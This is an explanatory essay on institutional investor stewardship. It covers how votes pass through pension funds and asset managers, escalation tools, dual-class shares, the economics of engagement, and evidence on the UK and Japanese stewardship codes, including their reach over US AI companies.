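# Investor Stewardship Codes and Shareholder Engagement on AI Governance

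## What is investor stewardship, and what can a shareholder do?

Investor stewardship is how an institutional investor, such as a pension fund or an insurance company, allocates and monitors the capital it manages for others and uses its rights over that capital. For shares in listed companies, this mostly means talking to boards and voting at shareholder meetings. It matters because institutions hold 47% of listed equity worldwide, according to the OECD's *Corporate Governance Factbook* (2025). Many countries now have a stewardship code, a set of principles, usually voluntary, under which investors report how they carry out this work. The United Kingdom issued its first code in 2010, and 40% of the jurisdictions covered in the OECD's *The rising role of institutional investors and stewardship responsibilities* (2026) have a code or similar principles. Investors at first pressed companies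 mainly about their boards, then about climate, and more recently some have raised artificial intelligence (AI).

### Who holds the vote

When a nurse pays into a workplace pension, the pension fund is the asset owner, which holds the capital for its beneficiaries. The fund usually hires an asset manager, a firm that invests other people's money for a fee, and the manager buys shares in companies. In the US, state law makes the board of directors responsible for running a company, and shareholders vote only on certain matters, including director elections, mergers and executive pay plans, according to *The Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026), a primer from the Congressional Research Service.

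The nurse has no vote, and whether the pension fund has one depends on how it invests. Under a segregated mandate, the manager runs a separate account for one client, who may cast the votes or leave them to the manager (Gomtsian and Gosling 2026, *The Emergence of Pass-Through Voting and its Implications for Shareholder Stewardship*). In a pooled fund, which combines many clients' money, the manager votes. The manager also votes when a saver buys an index fund directly. A pension fund in a pooled fund can send its manager an "expression of wish" about a coming vote. *Driving change through the voting chain*, a UK report on voting in pooled funds, describes this as communication outside the contract.

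In 2021 BlackRock announced that it would give some institutional clients in pooled funds a say in how their share of the votes is cast, and Vanguard, State Street and Legal & General followed. Clients choose a voting policy from a menu or, in some programmes, give their view on single items. So far this "pass-through voting" covers only a small fraction of UK equity votes, according to the pensions publication IPE, so managers still cast the votes for most pooled money. The pension fund still has a stewardship duty when its manager votes. *The UK Stewardship Code 2026* (2025), from the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the regulator in charge of the British code, says that asset owners and managers alike "cannot delegate their responsibility" for stewardship.

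As a result, voting is concentrated among a small number of large investors. In *The Agency Problems of Institutional Investors*, Bebchuk, Cohen and Hirst (2017) looked at the 20 largest US companies without a controlling shareholder. On average, the five largest institutional holders owned 20.8% of each company in 2016, and the largest 50 owned 44.2%. Shareholders voted only about 69% of the shares in the 2015 director elections, so those 50 institutions cast most of the votes. A large manager faces thousands of resolutions a year, so it does not study every one itself and draws on proxy advisers, firms that advise investors how to vote.

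### From a private meeting to a sale of the shares

Engagement is dialogue between an investor and a company, meant to change something the company does or discloses. If dialogue fails, the investor can take stronger steps, known as escalation.

Most engagement starts with a private meeting, and the board can listen to the investor and still change nothing. The investor needs staff senior enough for a chair to take seriously, and many end clients will not pay for their time. *A review of corporate governance in UK banks* (Walker, 2009), which the British prime minister commissioned after the banking crisis, recorded this complaint.

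A letter costs little more and leaves a record. In May 2026, before SpaceX's planned stock market listing, the heads of three large US public pension systems wrote to the rocket company, which had bought the AI developer xAI. *Letter to SpaceX re: IPO* (Levine, DiNapoli and Frost, 2026) asked the company to adopt one vote per share, or at least to end its founder's extra votes within seven years, and requested a meeting. When several investors approach a company together, which is called collaborative engagement, they share the cost. The three also published their letter, which made it a public statement, though neither a letter nor a public statement binds the board. Publicity costs little money, but Walker found fund managers wary of it because a quiet disagreement can turn into a stand-off that embarrasses the investor.

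Voting against a director is the mildest step with legal force. It costs almost nothing extra, since most investment funds have to vote anyway, but it can put business at risk because asset managers earn fees from running companies' staff retirement plans. Bebchuk and colleagues cite research in which fund families with business ties to a company sided with its management more often in close votes. The outcome can be binding because shareholders have the power to elect and remove directors. However, under the default rule in the US state of Delaware, the candidate with the most votes wins, so a director without a rival can keep the seat with a single favourable vote. Many large companies have adopted a majority standard instead.

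To be sure of unseating a director, an investor has to put up a rival candidate and campaign for votes in a proxy contest. Gantchev (2010) estimated in *The Costs of Shareholder Activism* that a campaign ending in a proxy contest cost $10.71 million on average. Budgets for the largest contests since 2021 have run to tens of millions, according to *Counting the cost of a proxy fight* (Booth, 2025). A US investor with 5% or more of the shares also faces much heavier disclosure duties once it seeks to influence control of the company.

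A shareholder proposal, a resolution that a shareholder puts on the company's ballot, is far cheaper. US companies must print qualifying proposals in their own voting materials, so the sponsor pays little or nothing. Nearly all such proposals are requests. *Stockholder Proposals*, by Fisch, Haan and colleagues, explains that Delaware law gives the board authority over the company, so shareholders may not order directors to act except on matters that the law reserves to shareholders, such as changing the bylaws. A board may therefore ignore a proposal that a majority supports, but it takes some risk in doing so because the same shareholders vote on the directors. Boards often agree to part of a request before it reaches a vote. The usual escalation ladder therefore ranks proposals slightly too high, above votes against directors, which have more legal force. The right to file a proposal in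 the US is also insecure, and Manifest's *Your Vote Their Permission* (2026) calls it a "regulatory concession".

A lawsuit can bind the directors if the shareholder wins, but it is slow and expensive. In a derivative action, where a shareholder sues the directors on the company's behalf, any damages go to the company. Texas law also lets a listed company require a shareholder to hold as much as 3% of its stock before bringing a derivative action, as Levine and colleagues pointed out to SpaceX. At the $1.25 trillion valuation reported for SpaceX after the xAI deal, a 3% stake would be worth $37.5 billion. According to press reports, SpaceX also planned to require arbitration for securities claims, which would rule out class actions.

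Finally, a shareholder can sell the shares. The seller pays trading costs and perhaps accepts a lower price, gives up the vote, and is owed no response from the board. Walker called a sale "a blunt instrument." The price may fall, making capital slightly more expensive for the company, but if the buyer doesn't want to press for change, the company carries on as before. Index funds rarely have this option, because they must hold what the index holds. The pension systems that wrote to SpaceX expected to become its shareholders whether or not they liked its governance.

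### Dual-class shares

In a company with dual-class shares, some shares, usually the founders', carry more votes than others. The discussion so far has assumed that investors' votes are proportional to the money they invest, which is not true of these companies.

A hypothetical company, Tarn, has 100 million shares. The founders hold 10 million class B shares with ten votes each, which gives them 100 million votes. Outside shareholders, meaning those who are not founders, executives or holders of special voting stock, own the other 90 million shares, which are class A and carry one vote each. The founders therefore control 52.6% of the votes with 10% of the shares.

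Now suppose an outside shareholder files a proposal and every shareholder votes. Outside shareholders cast three-quarters of their votes, 67.5 million, in favour and the other 22.5 million against. The founders cast their 100 million votes against. Tarn reports 35.5% support and the proposal fails. It would have failed even if every outside shareholder had backed it, with 47.4% support.

Analysts therefore often calculate independent support, the share of votes in favour excluding the insiders' votes. At Tarn that is 67.5 million out of 90 million, or 75%. For a real company the figure is usually an estimate, because analysts have to assume how the insiders voted.

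The founders' votes also decide who sits on Tarn's board. Outside shareholders can embarrass the founders, sue them or sell their shares, but they cannot outvote them. The gap between ownership and voting power can be even wider. Press reports before the SpaceX listing gave Elon Musk about 42% of the equity and 79% of the votes.

### Who pays for engagement

Even where each share has one vote, investors have a weak incentive to use their votes well. For example, an index fund might hold 5% of a $20 billion company, a stake worth $1 billion. If serious engagement costs $2 million and raises the company's value by 0.1%, or $20 million, shareholders as a group gain ten times the cost. But the fund that does the work pays the whole $2 million, and its own stake rises by only $1 million. The collective-action problem behind stewardship codes is that this fund, like every other holder of its size,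 does better to wait for someone else to act.

Suppose the cost falls to $500,000. The fund's clients would now come out ahead, but the decision belongs to the manager, who has to meet the cost out of fee income while the gain goes to the clients. Bebchuk and colleagues, who use the same $1 billion stake and 0.1% gain, give the manager 0.12% of the increase, the average fee on US equity index funds at the end of 2015. That is $1,200, and a manager who looked only to fees would spend no more than that. Write C for the cost of engaging, ΔV for the rise in the value of the fund's stake and α for the manager's fee as a fraction of assets. The manager then passes up every engagement for which

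α × ΔV < C < ΔV

although the clients would profit from each one. At an active fund charging 0.79% the limit is $7,900. The calculation is a little harsh, since a manager collects fees every year and a lasting gain would go on paying. Ten years of such fees would still bring in only $12,000.

Competition does not solve this problem, because rival funds that track the same index own the same company and receive the same gain without paying for the engagement. If the manager that engages raises its fee to cover the work, clients can move to a cheaper rival and still benefit. An active manager who gives the company less weight than the index does has even less reason to engage, because a rise in the company's value hurts the fund's performance relative to its benchmark.

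Staffing in 2016 fitted the theory. Vanguard had about 15 people for voting and stewardship at 13,000 companies, and BlackRock had 24 for 14,000, or less than one working day per company per year. However, the theory applies more to research and dialogue than to voting, which funds must do anyway and which costs little once someone has formed a view. Bebchuk and colleagues also acknowledge that well-meaning managers sometimes do better than one would expect from their incentives. Investors can also share the cost by engaging together, although Walker noted a concern that takeover rules may treat investors who coordinate as a "concert party", a group acting jointly to gain control.

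### What a stewardship code is, and why 2008 produced one

A stewardship code sets a public standard but does not have the force of law. The FRC's *UK Stewardship Code 2026* is voluntary. An investor that wants to be listed as a signatory sends the FRC a report, and the FRC assesses the reporting. The code does not give companies a right to engagement or require boards to agree with investors.

Stewardship codes come in two designs. Under one, "comply or explain", an investor either follows a provision or says publicly why it does not. *COBS 2.2B SRD requirements*, part of the handbook of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), contains a binding rule of this kind. A firm covered by the rule must either publish an engagement policy and report each year on how it has carried it out, or publish "a clear and reasoned explanation" of why it has not done so. A firm that holds shares for only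 a few weeks at a time could satisfy the rule by saying that it does not engage.

"Apply and explain" removes that option for the principles that fit an investor's business. According to the FRC's *UK Stewardship Code 2026 Factsheet*, the signatory accepts those principles and must show how it applied them, including what it did during the year and what resulted. Investors still have some latitude. For example, a pension fund that leaves all engagement to outside managers can report on how it oversees them. Under both approaches, the investor's duty is to disclose.

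The push for codes came from the banking crisis. Walker found "widespread acquiescence" among institutional investors as banks borrowed more to raise their returns. Fund managers who did see trouble were slow to act, and votes against bank resolutions rarely exceeded 10%. Walker thought shareholders had obligations in return for limited liability, which capped their losses while taxpayers' losses had no apparent limit. He therefore argued that large investors should accept a duty of stewardship or explain why their business model was incompatible with it.

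Walker preferred a code to legislation because he thought the problem was behaviour, and he doubted that "regulatory fiat" could improve it. Fund managers had also objected to any suggestion that engagement was the only right way to invest. Their trade committee had published a code in November 2009. Walker recommended that the FRC take over responsibility for a stewardship code, and that the financial regulator require fund managers to disclose whether they had committed to it. The FRC published its first code in 2010.

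Walker conceded that bank shareholders' tolerance of heavy borrowing "was not necessarily irrational", since they kept all the upside and could lose no more than their stakes. Some active investors had even pressed companies to borrow more. Better engagement by such shareholders would not by itself have made the banks safer for everyone else. Disclosure also doesn't change who pays for stewardship. Walker hoped that clients would use it to choose managers who took stewardship seriously, but a client who picks the cheaper index fund still receives the same gain from another manager's work.

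## What does the UK Stewardship Code ask of investors, and has it worked?

The UK Stewardship Code asks investors to publish a report on how they look after other people's money. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) has revised it three times since 2010. The reports have probably improved, and one careful study suggests that investors monitored British boards more closely after the FRC began grading the reports. The evidence that companies changed as a result is weaker.

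### Policy statements, 2010 to 2018

The UK's 2010 code, which the FCA describes as the first stewardship code in any major market, had seven one-sentence principles, and the 2012 revision changed little. According to *Did the Introduction of a Reputation Mechanism ...* (Bonacchi, Klein and colleagues, 2023), the fullest test of the code's effects, the 2012 principles asked investors to publish a stewardship policy, manage their conflicts of interest, monitor the companies they own, decide in advance when to escalate, act with other investors where appropriate, publish a voting policy and report periodically. If a company ignored a group of investors, the group should seek more meetings with the board, speak out before the shareholder meeting or put forward a resolution.

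British-authorised asset managers had to commit to the code or explain why it did not suit their business, according to FM Magazine's *Revising the UK's Stewardship Code*. Signatories published a statement explaining how they applied each principle, or why they did not. The code only "encouraged" them to review the statement every year, as the law firm MinterEllison notes in *Focus on outcomes not policies*. A manager could therefore sign, post a page of general intentions and never update it. The legal scholar Arsalidou called the exercise box-ticking in 2012. In 2015 Reisberg, also a legal scholar, found the statements full of boilerplate and thought "comply or explain" was too lax to give clients much information.

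In 2016 the FRC responded by grading the statements, but it did not check how investors had engaged. Tier 1 went to signatories that met its expectations and gave evidence of what they had done, Tier 2 to those that needed to improve, and Tier 3 to asset managers that needed to improve a great deal. About 60% of signatories reached Tier 1. Many of those in Tier 3 either asked the FRC how to move up or asked to be taken off the list, and the FRC abolished the tier in 2017.

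Sir John Kingman, who reviewed the FRC for the government in 2018, called the code "well-intentioned but ineffective", as quoted by the legal news service Out-Law. He wanted a revised code to concentrate on outcomes and effectiveness. He thought the government should seriously consider abolishing the code if it remained "simply a driver of boilerplate reporting". He also recommended replacing the FRC with a body that had clear statutory powers.

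### The 2020 Code and reporting on outcomes

The FRC kept the code and made it much longer. The 2020 version had twelve "apply and explain" principles for asset owners and managers and six for service providers, according to the FRC's *UK Stewardship Code* (2023). The code covered bonds, infrastructure and other assets as well as shares, partly because British investors had put more money into such assets and abroad, as IFLR's *PRIMER* explains. It also named climate change and other environmental, social and governance (ESG) issues.

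The larger change was in the reporting. Under the 2012 Code a manager could say that it would escalate if dialogue failed, whereas the 2020 Code required it to report each year on what it had done in the previous twelve months and what had come of it. The FRC read each report and accepted 125 of 189 applicants for its first list, according to Professional Pensions' *125 signatories accepted to new UK Stewardship Code*. The fund manager Schroders expressed "frustration" at its rejection.

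Signatories soon complained about the work the Code required. *The Stewardship Code and Shareholder Engagement* (Cheffins and Reddy, 2026) attributes the FRC's decision to cut the Code back to doubts that the 2020 version had increased engagement and to a change in the political climate. Ministers wanted business to be more accountable to society when the FRC wrote the 2020 Code, but by 2023 they wanted growth, and they added growth and competitiveness to the FRC's remit.

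### What the 2026 Code requires

The FRC published the current code in June 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It has six principles for asset owners and managers.

| Principle | Who reports on it | What the yearly report covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Integrate stewardship and investment | All | Main themes, how the investor ranked them, examples |
| 2. Respond to market-wide and systemic risks | All | Risks identified, work with policymakers, engagement with companies |
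| 3. Engage to maintain or enhance the value of assets | Investors that manage assets directly | Choice of issues, methods, progress, any escalation |
| 4. Exercise rights and responsibilities | Investors that manage assets directly or keep their votes | Voting records, proportion of shares voted, reasons for some votes |
| 5. Select and oversee external managers | Investors that use them | Stewardship terms in contracts, monitoring, any escalation |
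| 6. Monitor service providers | All | Use of proxy advisers and others, checks on their quality |

As a rough guide, an investor that manages at least 10% of its assets directly should report on Principle 3, and one that places at least 10% with outside managers should report on Principle 5. The FRC does not ask for a separate account of each fund.

Signatories now file two documents, which they may combine. The Policy and Context Disclosure covers matters that rarely change, such as the investor's clients, stewardship staff and conflicts of interest. It is due every four years, or sooner if the organisation changes substantially. The Activities and Outcomes Report is due every year and should cover setbacks as well as successes. The investor's governing body must approve both documents, and its chair, chief executive or chief investment officer must sign them.

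The 2020 code had separate principles for collaboration and escalation. The new code includes them as prompts under other principles. The FRC's *Feedback statement* (2025) explains that they are tools rather than ends in themselves, and that an investor may not need them in a given year. Some respondents feared that investors would do less of both as a result. Cheffins and Reddy say that the new code has also substantially downgraded the disclosure of outcomes. It does require less detail, but a signatory must still give examples of its engagement and explain what progress it made.

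The new code also treats proxy advisers separately for the first time. They must explain how they check their research and recommendations, how they wrote their standard voting policies and whom they consulted. They also disclose roughly what proportion of clients use standard and customised policies. These requirements could matter a good deal, since asset owners and managers interviewed for *The Influence of the UK Stewardship Code 2020 on practice and reporting* (Tilba, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) believed that a vote would follow the service provider's recommendation nine times out of ten.

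Some respondents to the consultation wanted stricter rules for proxy advisers, but the FRC declined because it does not regulate them. Sarah Wilson, a co-author of that study and chief executive of the proxy-voting firm Minerva Analytics, objected instead to the separate treatment of proxy advisers. She called it "as unhelpful as it is curious" and suspected that the FRC had given in to lobbying, according to *Definition Downgrade*, an article for Minerva (Grogan-Fenn, 2025).

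2026 is a transition year for existing signatories. The FRC (2025) promised not to remove any of them after their 2026 application, so that they could try out the new format. New applicants still have to pass an assessment.

### The dispute over the definition

The 2020 Code defined stewardship as allocating, managing and overseeing capital responsibly so that clients and beneficiaries gain value over the long term, which in turn brings "sustainable benefits for the economy, the environment and society". The 2026 definition refers only to creating "long-term sustainable value" for clients and beneficiaries. The economy, the environment and society now appear in the supporting text, which states that investors should have "regard to" them because beneficiaries' interests depend on them.

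The FRC made the change because some readers thought the old wording set separate goals that every signatory had to show it had met. Fund managers had worried about this before. Their trade body, the Investment Association (2019), said that an earlier draft conflicted with its members' duty to their clients by putting beneficiaries, the economy and society on an equal footing. Gosling argued in *Stewardship revisited* that wider benefits belong in the explanatory text, where they do not blur the core purpose.

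Minerva objected most to the statement in the consultation draft that good stewardship "may" lead to wider benefits. It argued that responsible stewardship always takes account of systematic risks, and that "may" made this sound optional. The FRC replaced the sentence with language modelled on section 172 of the Companies Act 2006, which requires directors to consider a company's effects on the community and the environment while pursuing its success. The Chartered Governance Institute welcomed the new wording because it brought investors' duties into line with those of directors.

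Savva raises a more serious objection in *Plus Ça Change, Plus c'est la Même Chose*. Some clients want their money to do good and would accept a lower return, but a definition that can easily be read as "financial value" may make it look improper to serve them. Savva also points out that beneficiaries do not all want the same thing. A member about to retire may prefer income now, even if it costs younger members later.

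The old definition required less of signatories than its defenders suggest. The FRC and the FCA had said in 2019 that wider benefits were an indirect result of seeking returns for clients, so no signatory had to give up returns for society's sake. The old wording did give investors some justification for pressing a company about harm to outsiders. Under the new wording, an investor doing so needs to show how the harm affects its own clients, unless those clients have asked for something more.

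### Who signs, and what they stand to lose

The last list under the 2020 Code had 291 signatories with £57.3 trillion under management, according to the FRC's *Latest signatories announced ahead of transition to UK Stewardship Code 2026* (2026). They were 197 asset managers, 75 asset owners and 19 service providers. The £57.3 trillion probably includes some money twice, since a pension fund and the manager it hires can both sign. Five months earlier there were 299 signatories, according to the FRC's *Latest signatories to UK Stewardship Code announced* (2025).

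By July 2026 there were 290 signatories, of which 191 had met the conditions of the new code, according to the FRC's *Latest UK Stewardship Code signatories confirmed during transition to the 2026 Code* (2026). Six of the 191 were new asset managers, so about seven organisations must have dropped off the list. Since the FRC was not removing anyone who reapplied, they had presumably merged or chosen not to reapply.

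An investor that loses its signatory status pays no fine and keeps all its rights as a shareholder, but it may lose business. Bonacchi and colleagues give the example of Scottish Widows, a pension provider with more than £190 billion that invests only with signatories. A former London investment banker told them that winning Scottish Widows' money was critical to attracting other British pension funds. Respondents to the FRC's consultation mentioned the "commercial sensitivity" of signatory status when they asked for a gentle transition.

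In 2010, the Cambridge company lawyer Brian Cheffins predicted that the code would miss a large part of the market because foreign institutions did not have to sign and would stay away. But the biggest ones did sign, including BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, which were all in Tier 1. Bonacchi and colleagues counted 416 graded signatories among the institutions that owned shares in large British companies, and 231 of them (55.5%) came from outside the UK. Another 1,916 institutions in the sample had not signed. Together, these non-signatories owned an average of 26% of each company between 2014 and 2018, compared with 34% for Tier 1 investors, so the code still missed a large part of the market.

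### Did the reports get better?

The FRC concluded in 2017 that its grades had improved signatories' statements, and Dionysia Katelouzou of King's College London agreed two years later. Reports became longer under the 2020 Code, but not always clearer. Savva found it hard to tell when signatories had applied their policies or what the results had been. Pension funds and their asset managers sometimes reported the same engagement, which made it unclear who had done the work.

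The FRC (2026) published its first review of reporting under the new code in November. About 70% of reports were shorter than the year before, and the average cut was 20%. The FRC praised the case studies of engagement and found that some signatories needed to say more about how they oversaw outside managers. Shorter reports save staff time and are easier to read, but their length is weak evidence of what investors did.

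### Did investors behave differently?

The main evidence on the 2020 Code is a study by Tilba and colleagues, which the FRC commissioned. They surveyed asset managers and interviewed managers and asset owners between May and September 2021. Of the managers surveyed, 61% thought the code had made engagement moderately better, 16% thought it had made it very much better, and 24% saw no change. In the past one to two years, 90% said they had escalated by writing letters, 85% by voting against management and 70% by voting against a director's re-election. Only 30% had put forward a shareholder resolution, and 10% had gone to court. Nearly half of the managers interviewed had reservations about joining other investors, partly because of takeover rules and competition between firms.

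These answers warrant some caution. The participants had all applied to become signatories and were awaiting the FRC's decision, so they had good reason to speak well of its code. Minerva, one of the organisations behind the research, is itself a signatory and sells help with code reports. The study also had no comparison group, and some participants could not say how much they had contributed to an engagement's success.

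Its claims about staffing and organisation are easier to believe. Every organisation in the sample had restructured in some way to bring stewardship closer to investment decisions, and the large managers averaged 22 people who spent most of their time on stewardship. But teams had begun to grow before the 2020 Code. BlackRock's nearly doubled between 2016 and 2019, to 45 people.

Bonacchi and colleagues provide a better test, although only of the 2016 grades, not the whole code. They looked at votes on management proposals that the proxy adviser ISS had contested, and treated a high vote against as a sign of active monitoring. Their main sample was 245 companies with Tier 1 investors that stayed in the FTSE 350, an index of the largest British listed companies, from 2009 to 2018. They compared these with 964 other London-listed companies that had no Tier 1 investors. After 2016, votes against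 management rose more at the companies with Tier 1 investors. The researchers think investors engaged more in order to protect a reputation that clients could now see.

The comparison is imperfect because every FTSE 350 company had a Tier 1 investor, so the comparison group had to come from outside the index and consisted mostly of smaller companies. The study used statistical matching to reduce this problem. It also measured the total vote at each company, which does not show who cast the extra votes against. Even so, the result is evidence against Kingman's view that the grades were uninformative. It also partly answers Reisberg, because it suggests that statements can affect conduct once someone independent grades them.

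The FRC no longer publishes grades. It privately told Bonacchi and colleagues that only investors that would have reached Tier 1 could sign the 2020 Code. Existing signatories do not face that test in 2026.

Cheffins and Reddy call the evidence on the 2020 Code "fragmentary" and see no meaningful improvement in engagement. They blame dispersed share ownership and weak incentives, which they say no change of wording can fix. Since neither brief principles nor, apparently, detailed ones have worked, they regard the 2026 Code as "the end of the road" for attempts to raise engagement through a stewardship code. Savva expects the 2026 Code to contribute very little because it still relies on clients to spot and punish poor stewardship.

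Reddy (2021) noted that the largest managers do engage on broad risks that affect many companies at once, and suggested that the code could focus on improving that work instead of asking for the close attention to single companies that Walker had wanted. Principle 2 of the 2026 Code partly takes this approach.

### Did companies change?

Bonacchi and colleagues also tracked companies' carbon emissions, the proportion of women on their boards and in their workforces, and the proportion of independent directors. After 2016 the FTSE 350 companies improved more on these measures than British companies without Tier 1 investors, and more than a group drawn from 338 Frankfurt-listed companies that did have Tier 1 investors. Germany had no stewardship code, so the researchers attribute the difference to the British grades. This finding is weaker than the one on votes, because any other pressure that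 fell on large British companies after 2016 and not on German ones could have had a similar effect.

Earlier research found no effect on the quality of companies' reported earnings. *The UK Stewardship Code and investee earnings quality* (Lu, Christensen and colleagues, 2018) tested whether companies produced more reliable profit figures when their investors complied with the code. It used accruals quality, a measure of how well the non-cash items in reported profit match a company's actual cash flows. In a sample of large listed British companies from 2013, investors' compliance was reasonably high. A thesis on the same question, *Does compliance with the UK Stewardship Code by institutional investors ...*, found no significant evidence that compliance improved earnings quality, even after it allowed for how well investors had complied. These results are limited evidence about whether the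 code works, because it was only three years old in 2013 and few investors would have engaged with companies about their accruals.

### AI and companies listed in the United States

The 2026 Code does not mention AI. It lists issues that signatories should consider, including strategy, risk, audit quality, pay and climate change, and lets them set their own priorities. An investor could report on AI as a systemic risk under Principle 2 or as a subject of engagement under Principle 3. An investor could also leave AI out and still meet the Code's requirements.

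The code can reach US companies because it applies to investors, wherever the companies they hold are listed. The January 2026 list of signatories includes BlackRock, State Street, Capital Group and T. Rowe Price, as well as the proxy advisers ISS and Glass Lewis. If a British pension fund invests in a global index fund run by one of these managers, and the index fund holds shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, the manager's vote on an AI proposal at Alphabet is part of the stewardship it reports on. The pension fund can then ask about that vote. Signatories must also indicate how their stewardship differs between countries. Coverage may depend on which company in a group signs. BlackRock's parent company is on the list, whereas the Vanguard signatory is Vanguard Asset Management, Limited.

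This gives the FRC no power over Alphabet. It can at most refuse to list the manager, and a US firm with few British pension clients would hardly notice. The German comparison is also discouraging. If Bonacchi and colleagues are right, Tier 1 investors put their extra effort into British companies, where it most helped their reputation with the FRC, and companies in Frankfurt with the same kind of owners saw no comparable improvement. The 2026 Code gives investors no stronger reason to engage with companies in California.

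## What does Japan's Stewardship Code ask of investors, and has it worked?

Japan's Stewardship Code asks institutional investors to talk to the companies they invest in, disclose their votes and publish how they carry out stewardship. The Financial Services Agency (FSA), Japan's financial regulator, issued it in February 2014 and has revised it three times. Its form came from Britain's code, but its aim was nearly the opposite. Some domestic institutions have since voted against the heads of unprofitable companies more often. The evidence that companies changed is mixed, and much of it concerns one very large pension fund that pressed its asset managers to engage with companies and paid some of them extra to do so.

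### Why Japan wanted more demanding shareholders

The Japanese government worried that companies took too little risk, whereas Walker had wanted British institutions to restrain banks that took too much. Miyajima and Saito (2019) explain that managers ran Japanese companies cautiously because shareholders had too little influence and employees had too much. Many companies held cash that they could have invested or paid out. The code was part of "Abenomics", Prime Minister Shinzo Abe's programme to revive the economy. According to the legal publication asialaw, it was meant to raise the value of listed companies through better governance.

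Goto (2018), in *The Logic and Limits of Stewardship Codes*, sees the Japanese code mainly as an attempt to get domestic institutions that had sided with managers to put returns first. A code can plausibly help with that, because an institution with business ties to a company finds it harder to vote for a poor chief executive once it has published a voting policy. A code can do much less about the collective-action problem, which also discourages investors from speaking up.

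The Financial Services Agency's *Principles for Responsible Institutional Investors* (2025), the consultation draft of the current version, has eight principles. Under the first seven, investors should publish policies on stewardship, conflicts of interest and voting. They should also monitor companies, engage with them, report to clients and develop the skills to do this well. The eighth principle covers service providers such as proxy advisers. Under the British code of 2012, investors were expected to decide in advance when to escalate. None of the Japanese principles includes this expectation, and under Principle 4 investors should instead reach "an understanding in common" with the company. The code is voluntary and works by "comply or explain".

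### Cross-shareholdings

Japanese companies and banks have long held one another's shares to cement business ties, a practice known as cross-shareholding. A supplier that owns part of its customer votes for the customer's management because it wants to keep the contract, and a bank does the same for a borrower. Financial institutions began selling these stakes in the 1990s, but they still held about 20% of the Tokyo market in 2015, according to the working-paper version of Tsukioka's *The Impact of Japan's Stewardship Code on Shareholder Voting*.

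Such holders make it much harder for everyone else to win a vote. If a fraction *f* of the votes always goes to management, opponents need more than 0.5 / (1 − *f*) of the rest. In Tsukioka's sample, other companies owned an average of 28.4% of each company and banks owned 3.4%. If all of them backed management, opponents would need about 73% of the remaining votes. (Some of the corporate holders were presumably parent companies rather than business partners, but they too tend to support the board.)

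The code does not apply to such shareholders, because they do not invest on behalf of clients. It could influence only the institutions in between, such as insurers and trust banks. A Japanese trust bank manages pension money and may also lend to the companies whose shares it votes.

### The revisions of 2017, 2020 and 2025

After 2014 some signatories published yearly totals of their votes for each type of proposal. A client could see how often a trust bank had opposed directors, but not whether it had opposed any at companies that borrowed from it. The 2017 revision asked investors to disclose their votes company by company. It also asked asset managers to set up safeguards against conflicts of interest, such as an independent committee to oversee voting.

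The 2020 revision added sustainability to the definition of stewardship, provided it fits the investor's strategy. It also allowed investors to apply the code to assets other than shares and added the principle on service providers.

In June 2025 the Financial Services Agency shortened the code for the first time, having concluded that more detailed requirements might defeat the purpose of "comply or explain" (*Revision of the Stewardship Code*, 2025). The revision cut roughly a quarter of the footnotes and dropped the expectation of a review every three years. It also made two substantive additions.

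The first concerns who owns the shares. Funds usually hold shares through custodians, so a company's register may not show which investor decides how to vote. Under the new guidance, an investor should tell a company about its holding when the company asks, and should publish in advance how it will respond to such requests. The English wording refers to the "status" of the shares. Takayama, a member of the expert panel that worked on the revision, warned that a foreign investor could think it only had to say whether it held any shares, not how many. The Financial Services Agency's *The Third Meeting of the Expert Panel on the Stewardship Code (2024)* (2025) records her request to clarify that companies should be told the number. The agency's sign-up instructions, in its *Finalisation of Japan's Stewardship Code (Third revision)* (2025), do refer to "how many shares you own/hold".

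The second addition concerns collaborative engagement, which the earlier text said investors could undertake "as necessary". The panel dropped those words from its draft, called collaborative engagement "an important option", and added that investors should consider whether their method will lead to constructive dialogue. Nishimura, a panel member from the manufacturer Sumitomo Riko, wanted to keep "as necessary" and pointed out that Britain was moving in the opposite direction. Collaboration is still optional, so an investor that always engages alone complies with the code.

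Securities law had been a bigger obstacle to joint engagement than the code's wording. An investor with more than 5% of a Japanese company must file public reports, and the rule adds together the stakes of "joint holders" who have agreed to act together. Fund managers could therefore pass the threshold by coordinating. An institution that made an "act of material proposal" to a company also lost the right to report less often. Parliament amended the law in 2024, and the FSA then clarified both terms so that investors could hold deeper discussions and engage together, according to Mondo Visione's *Laws, Regulations, And Q&As With Regard To The "Act Of Material Proposal"* (2025). The new rules have applied since 1 May 2026. They address the worry British investors also have about forming a "concert party", and probably matter more than the code's change from "as necessary" to "important option".

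### Who has signed

An investor joins by announcing on its website that it accepts the code, publishing the required policies and notifying the FSA. The agency lists the investor but, unlike the British regulator, does not assess the quality of its reporting. According to an FSA notice in Mondo Visione's *Stewardship Code* (2026), the list had 350 names at the end of 2025: 218 investment managers, 88 pension funds, 26 insurers, 6 trust banks and 12 others. This total somewhat overstates acceptance of the current code, because it includes every investor that accepted any version and stayed on the list. Only 282 had accepted the 2025 revision by the deadline for updating their disclosures. All the insurers and trust banks had done so, but 53 of the investment managers had not.

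The largest asset owner on the list is the Government Pension Investment Fund (GPIF), which invests the reserves of Japan's public pensions. In its *Endorsement to the Third Revision of Japan's Stewardship Code* (2025), GPIF adopted "Comply and Explain", meaning that it will describe its activities even where it follows the code.

### Did institutions vote differently?

The best evidence on voting comes from Tsukioka (2020), *The impact of Japan's stewardship code on shareholder voting*. The working paper examines votes on the appointment of chief executives and other top managers at 3,601 non-financial companies from 2010 to 2016. Tsukioka tested whether opposition at less profitable companies (those with a return on equity below their industry's median) grew more after February 2014 where signatories owned more of the shares.

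Trust banks that had signed the code and had not lent to the company became more critical of management. For each extra percentage point of a company they owned, votes against the chief executive rose by about half a percentage point more at less profitable companies than at more profitable ones. Signatory trust banks that had lent to the company showed no clear change. The working paper found that signatory insurers became more critical whether or not they had lent to the company, but the published version reports the effect only for those that had not. Pension funds and foreign investors, which were already more critical, became more so. Banks and corporate shareholders continued to support management.

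The pattern is consistent with the code making investors less deferential to management, but not enough to outweigh their interests as lenders. The change was also small. The average vote against a chief executive rose from 2.8% before the code to 3.3% afterwards, and shareholders almost never rejected anyone. Signatory trust banks held only 0.46% of the average company on their own account.

Even this change is hard to attribute entirely to the code, for two reasons. Trust banks that had not signed the code showed no change, but they owned an average of only 0.04% of each company, too little for a useful comparison. In 2015, the proxy adviser ISS also began recommending votes against top managers at companies whose return on equity had averaged less than 5% over five years, unless it was improving. Many foreign investors follow ISS, so its policy may explain much of their shift.

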